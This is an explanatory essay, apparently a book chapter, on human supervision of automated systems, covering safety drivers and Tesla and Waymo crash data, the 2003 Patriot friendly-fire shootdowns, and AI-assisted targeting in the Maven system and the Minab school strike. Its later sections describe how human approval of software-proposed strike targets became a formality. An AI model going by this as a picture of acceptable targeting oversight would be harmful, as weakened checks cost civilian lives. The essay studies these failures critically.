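The safety driver may have become what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology rather than the person. Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash.

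One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and was draining the reactor, but the control room's readings were misleading. The operators thought too much water was flowing in, so they shut off emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

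The Tempe crash fits her idea only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car at any moment by pressing the brake. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but an attentive operator would have had several seconds. Uber, however, had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, added the delay and given one person a job that decades of research had shown people do badly. The criminal courts held only Vasquez responsible.

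### Tesla's Autopilot and the Benavides verdict

Uber could select, train and film its operators, but a company that sells driver assistance relies on whoever buys the car to supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known Level 2 system, combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with steering that keeps the car in its lane.

The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 and closed it in April 2024, as Teslarati reported. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the investigators' review of 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The investigators had detailed enough data on 109 crashes to tell how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 of these, it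 had been visible for at least five seconds, which is about how long Vasquez had.

In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled every car in the United States with Autopilot. In a filing that NHTSA later quoted, it conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and cut off access to the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

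That percentage is the share of cars with the new software and doesn't measure how many drivers now watch the road. NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked, partly because updated cars had kept crashing. According to The Verge Today, some of the changes applied only if owners opted in, and owners could reverse them.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered how to divide the blame for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

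In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Accardi, in *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*, describes the result as a $329 million verdict against Tesla, but that figure includes McGee's share. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, and said it would appeal. Unlike the criminal case in Arizona, this one held the company financially liable for its part in a driver's inattention.

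### How attention changes over weeks of use

New users of such a system may watch it closely, so a short test drive shows little about how they behave later. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund, has followed drivers for a month at a time.

In a study published in 2020 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 20 volunteers borrowed cars for a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls both steering and speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. Once they were used to the steering function, they were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

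A second study, from 2024, followed 14 people who had not used Autopilot before. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with it on and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. The warnings become more insistent if the driver does not respond, and the number that got past the first stage fell by 64% between the first week and the last. The drivers seem to have learned how little they had to do to silence the warnings, rather than to pay more attention, because they also did other things and looked away more around the time of the warnings.

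Both groups were small, and the volunteers knew cameras were filming them, which probably made them more careful than usual. Drivers can also take both hands off the wheel and still watch the road. Still, the Autopilot study suggests a weakness in the recall, because a stricter warning system can train drivers to respond to warnings without making them better at noticing a stopped lorry.

### The investigations of 2025 and 2026

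Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system in privately owned cars, and Tesla now calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with the system on. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Reuters (2025).

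In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an older investigation, into crashes in sun glare or other poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million Teslas, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In 2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, with software to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its internal data had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently,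 so there may have been more.

To supervise such a car, a driver must notice without help when the cameras' view is impaired. Tesla, meanwhile, said in August 2025 that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company about this and other statements it had made that month.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) covers new entries in the federal crash records. An entry means a company reported the system as engaged, which does not prove the system caused the crash. The public versions are redacted, so outsiders can seldom tell what the car or the driver did.

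### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the table are approximate and are calculated from the percentages and differences the company gives.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
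|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Waymo counts every such crash in which one of its taxis hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. This includes crashes into a taxi stopped in the road, but not into one parked in a parking space. Waymo calculates the human rate by dividing the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes on non-motorway roads in the counties where it operates by the miles people drove on those roads. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes.

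Waymo also raises the human rate for all injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment rests on national estimates and may not be right for each city, but Waymo's rate is lower with or without it. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

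Waymo is compared with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Waymo's figures also include no driving in snow and don't account for the time of day. Some people drive older cars, but this seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

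Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate Waymo's 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths.

The method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, but the researchers work for Waymo. The IIHS has since done its own count, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It went through the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

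The results varied between cities. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also criticised the federal data because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Some safety advocates also consider Waymo's data incomplete, Hawkins reported in The Verge. One clear gap is that crash rates leave out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations. CBT News reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating its software to fix the problem.

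### What the remote staff do

Waymo's taxis can contact a remote worker when they meet something unusual, such as a blocked street. The worker looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route, but the software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. Waymo says an outside auditor has confirmed that this follows industry practice and that the cars count as autonomous.

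The human role therefore depends on the decision. People are out of the loop for avoiding collisions, because nobody is in a position to brake for a child who runs into the road. But a person is in the loop when a taxi stops and waits for an answer about a closed lane. Remote staff respond to a request, and the car can usually wait safely for the answer. They don't have to stay alert for hours in case something happens, which is the task Vasquez failed at.

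Remote assistants can be overwhelmed if many cars need help at once. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car sent a request that took 30 seconds to answer, the last would wait more than 20 minutes. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, stationary taxis blocked junctions and Waymo suspended the service.

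### A half-attentive supervisor or none

Waymo's record suggests that a fully automated car confined to a limited area can be safer than one that depends on a half-attentive supervisor. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has published a fair comparison of Level 2 and Level 4 cars on the same streets. Tesla has told customers and investors that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter that relies on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading.

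Removing the supervisor does not by itself make a car safe. Uber's test car had lidar, radar, detailed maps and a fixed route, much like a Waymo taxi, but its software was much worse, and it would have been even more dangerous without an operator. Removing the supervisor matters because engineers who cannot count on a human to step in have to make the car handle every emergency, whereas Uber could leave the hardest ones to Vasquez. The riskiest stage is probably when the software is good enough that people stop watching but not good enough to drive safely without them.

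Developers have not found a way to skip testing with a safety driver. Waymo did it too, and the IIHS counted 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 25 of which happened under human supervision. A driverless taxi also works only where its company has prepared for it, while a Level 2 system can help with a long motorway journey almost anywhere.

Tesla is now trying to move to driverless taxis. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over the driving. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A month later the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency lists four reports of this,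 none involving a crash.

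## The Patriot missile battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

A driverless taxi that cannot interpret a street can usually stop and wait for an answer. Air-defence crews have no time to wait when a missile is approaching, so armies automated much of air defence decades before carmakers automated driving. The US Army's Patriot, which entered service in 1984, uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires its own missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

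### The argument from speed

A missile descending at 1,500 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in ten seconds. In that time a crew would have to notice it, identify it, work out where it was heading, and launch an interceptor at the right moment. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, criticises how the Army used the Patriot. But in *Patriot Wars* (2017) he accepts that people cannot directly control such an engagement, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried to approve every shot.

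The argument is weaker for aircraft, which are slower and often friendly. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, firing at the wrong target would have mattered far less than missing a warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Hawley's early studies found its automatic rules too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use them.

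That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds the crews had stopped, but the Army left the war confident in the system and kept using automatic mode.

In 2003 the Patriots did their main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. At least eight of these engagements succeeded, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A system that made only one serious mistake per million observations would still make two if it made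 two million observations.

### How a Patriot classifies a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. As the radar follows an object, the computer records its movement as a track. It classifies the object by comparing the track with stored criteria, then displays a symbol for that type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals.

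One criterion is whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded challenge, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. In Iraq, all coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply may only mean that equipment on the aircraft or at the battery is broken.

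In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop), whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without halting it. Semi-automatic mode gives the operator more say, but the operator is still approving a shot at something the computer has already labelled.

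### The Tornado, 23 March

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. At 2.48 am local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. When the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply.

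The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The ministry does not state whether the battery was in automatic mode.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available at less than ten seconds. The British board's figure is probably better, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

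The board identified several safeguards that had failed before the crew made their decision.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | Would fixing it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning | Yes: a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch |
| The battery's IFF | Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes | Perhaps, unless the Tornado's fault had silenced Mode 1 as well |
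| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Probably: the board wanted tighter criteria based on Iraq's known weapons |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through another battery's radio | Probably: a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friend |
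| Firing doctrine and training | Instructors had taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Probably: the computer would likely have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for where the Patriots were | Perhaps: the Tornado might have taken another route |

The Tornado's crew could not have known about most of this. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could have used it only if they had known that theirs had failed.

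### The F/A-18, 2 April

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that hit the radar, but nobody was hurt. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

By then, commanders had left batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This was meant to give people a second look at each target and, in effect, put a human back in the loop.

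On 2 April, White was flying back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot killed him near Karbala. Hawley and US Central Command, which ran the war, give different accounts of how this happened.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a new type with its own radar seeker, searched for the ballistic missile, found none and hit White's jet.

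According to Central Command's summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told headquarters, which agreed. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more confident, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the summary gave no details.

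The accounts agree that the system reported a ballistic missile and that people at headquarters believed it. They differ on whether anyone at headquarters meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the precaution failed because the same order both prepared a launcher and approved a shot, and the person who gave it meant only to prepare the launcher.

Neither Hawley nor The Washington Post gives the result of any IFF check on White's jet. If the radar was tracking a false target, IFF could hardly have identified it, since no aircraft was there to reply.

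An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Hawley's explanation: drills and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley and his colleagues spent months reading the investigators' reports, interviewing people and watching crews train. They concluded that the problems began years before the shootdowns.

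After the Gulf War, the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced people and trained them less, even as upgrades made the system more complicated. Crews practised fixed procedures until they could do them quickly, and the Army judged them ready for combat on that basis. They got little practice at deciding whether a track made sense. The Army's investigators criticised the "rote drills" and, in a classified report that Hawley quotes, called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

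Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training didn't cover this, so they also had little reason to doubt what they saw on the screen. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

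Over about 25 years, each upgrade to the Patriot added some automation, and the operators' job changed "by degrees" from controlling engagements to supervising a computer. Nobody had decided to run the system this way, and training, staffing and testing methods did not change to match.

Hawley had warned the Army about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. One of the later investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The early warning makes his explanation more convincing than one developed afterwards, but it also gives him a stake in being right. His evidence shows how crews trained, but he could not compare them with better-trained crews facing the same tracks.

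Trusting the Patriot was also usually right. US crews fired at 11 targets, of which 9 were real ballistic missiles and the other two were the Tornado and White's jet. The system was right in 9 of the 10 cases where crews engaged a supposed ballistic missile, and wrong the only time they engaged a supposed anti-radiation missile. Hawley says that crews have to learn when to trust a system and when to check it. A crew trained this way might have been more suspicious of the track that turned out to be the Tornado.

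### Broken equipment, missing links and late testing

Automation bias can explain only part of the Tornado's loss, because the Patriot crew had very little evidence against what the computer showed. The first shortfall the Defense Science Board listed was identification. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was the lack of a shared picture of the sky. Patriot batteries, other radars and command aircraft could not reliably exchange and match their tracks, which left some batteries largely on their own. The third was the Patriot's mostly automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

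Ding (2024) traces the accidents to how the Army bought the system. The contractor, Raytheon, worked from specifications fixed at the start, and soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changes were expensive. Hawley, who makes the same criticism, told Ding that the controls on one early version were so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change the settings. The Army fielded that version anyway. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

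The British board's findings count against that doubt, at least for the Tornado. The crew had only a minute, but they could have waited for part of it, and the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft. They would have needed a good reason to wait while a missile seemed to be coming at them. With better training, they could have known that such alarms were sometimes false, and with a working link to headquarters, they could have learned that friendly aircraft were landing nearby. The two explanations are therefore partly complementary.

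Better communications would not necessarily have saved White. In Central Command's account, the batteries and headquarters were in contact, and this made them more confident in a mistaken identification. Ding reports that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. If that happened, the same fault affected both radars, so the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first.

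### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred their crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that getting approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, and the Patriots did not fire again. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

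The British fixes were narrower. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and an IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off. A crew that knew its IFF was broken could then follow the existing procedure, even if Patriot operators got no better at spotting false alarms.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training to support them. People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Aegis, the ship's automated combat system, gave correct altitude readings for the climbing aircraft, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding notes that the display did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings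 themselves under pressure.

The Army rewrote much of the Patriot's software and tested a larger control centre at battalion level, so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. During the test, crews still made friendly-fire errors like those of 2003, and Hawley called them "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that operators' training did not fully prepare them to use the new software.

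By 2017 instructors were using incidents like those in Iraq to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

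## Software that proposes targets: Maven, Lavender and the strike on a school in Minab

A Patriot crew has seconds to act because a missile is already on its way. Officers who plan strikes on buildings usually have days or longer, but an air force that wants to hit hundreds of targets a day has to find, check and approve them at that rate. To keep up, some armed forces now use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The United States used one called Maven in its war on Iran in 2026, and Israel reportedly used another, Lavender, in Gaza.

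### From sensor to strike

The table follows an invented example, a rocket launcher hidden in an orchard.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Puts a radar trace and a drone video of the orchard on one map | Supply much of the intelligence and maintain the databases |
| Detection | Marks a shape in the video as a probable launcher | Confirm or reject the label |
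| Nomination | Proposes the launcher as a target | Check the intelligence and the legal position |
| Ranking | Places it third on a list of 40 | Change the order if they disagree |
| Pairing | Suggests a jet ten minutes away and a suitable bomb | Accept the suggestion or choose another |
| Approval | Displays the case for the strike | A commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Passes on the coordinates | A crew releases the weapon |

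A commander who must approve each strike is in the loop, and software that proposes one target works at about level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. But before the commander decides, the software may have influenced which sites the commander sees, in what order and with what evidence, much as the grocery app chose the three baskets.

Maven covers most of these steps. In Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested munitions and a line of attack. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

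Buildings are identified differently from the launcher. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that US analysts compile lists of fixed sites years before a war and military lawyers review them. Other staff check each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The software receives each listed building as a database entry that somebody has already labelled. Better image recognition does not help with a wrong label unless someone runs it on a recent picture of the site.

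### Maven from 2017 to the war on Iran

The US defence department began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Contractors trained software to pick out people and vehicles, at first on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. US forces were using the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its staff protested. The data-analysis company Palantir replaced it and built the Maven Smart System, which officers now use to view the data and plan strikes.

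In new terrain, the early software detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly, and at times fewer than 10%, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put accuracy at about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old and measure how well objects are recognised in images, so they are weak evidence of how well Maven handles a list of known buildings.

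Officers sometimes acted on its detections anyway. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. The commander approved the strike, but had to judge the vehicle in the middle of a raid, after the software had drawn attention to it.

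The scale was much larger in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's pace averaged one target every 86 seconds or less. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems generate as many targets as possible but do not address whether more strikes bring victory.

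Accounts differ on how many of these targets software proposed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents while other AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. The difference matters for the Minab strike because the target was a building that had been in US files for years.

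### The strike on 28 February

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children by Bloomberg's count. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and early reports gave as many as 175.

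The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2018 the images also showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

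The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door that day, and Iran is not known to have Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East as head of Central Command (Centcom), conceded only that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. He also said the Pentagon's inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

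The Pentagon had given the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to KEYT. In late October the Pentagon had still not published the findings, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Public information about the causes therefore comes from outside investigators and anonymous officials.

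### What officials told Bloomberg

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review described several failures that together led to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a detailed summary, but its headline overstates AI's role, because the officials named AI as only one of the causes.

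US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, and the people choosing targets seven years later never saw the note.

Planners relied on old satellite pictures, and a reviewer who saw only those had little reason to doubt the label. Newer commercial pictures showed the wall and the playground, and anyone who compared the two sets would have had good reason to stop.

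Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts of about 90% to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up this team's work.

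The school was among the sites Maven recommended attacking on the first day, according to EconoTimes, which also summarises Bloomberg's report. Staff used Maven to finish target lists in minutes rather than the hours they had taken in earlier conflicts. Some at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, and some expected it to warn them if the intelligence on a site was stale or inconsistent, but it gave no warning about Minab.

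If the officials are right, this was automation bias, specifically an error of omission. The staff had also misunderstood what the software did. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its position is reasonable as a description of the product, but it means that the users expected the software to make a check that Palantir considered their job, and apparently nobody made it.

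### Human error or AI error

The first reports suggested that people, rather than AI, were at fault. In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who compiled the target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it could compare far more images than people can, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes does not suggest that he had seen the inquiry's findings.

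None of this contradicts Bloomberg's account. Analysts entered the wrong label and failed to correct it, which was a human error. Software then carried the label into a strike plan much faster than before, and people approved the plan. Petraeus is very probably right that a person made the final decision, but that person's role may have been only a formality. Maven may mainly have removed the hours in which somebody might have looked at a recent photograph.

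It is uncertain how much those hours would have helped. US forces hit wrong targets long before Maven existed. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners confused it with a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases they checked had the wrong address for the embassy. That error passed through several rounds of human review. The error in Minab would probably have been easier to catch, because the school appeared in public business listings, but only if someone had been assigned to check.

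### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in a September 2026 report that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, and were not stray shots aimed at the base, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

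According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly because it had not properly verified the target, a failure the mission called "beyond mere negligence". The mission did not need to show that anyone knew the building was a school. On this reasoning, a commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming an out-of-date database, whether a person or a program retrieved the entry.

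"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and the report is not binding. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House dismissed the findings, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility.

### More AI to check the targets

Central Command responded partly by giving the software more to do. The Yeshiva World, again relying on Bloomberg, reports that the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The command also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

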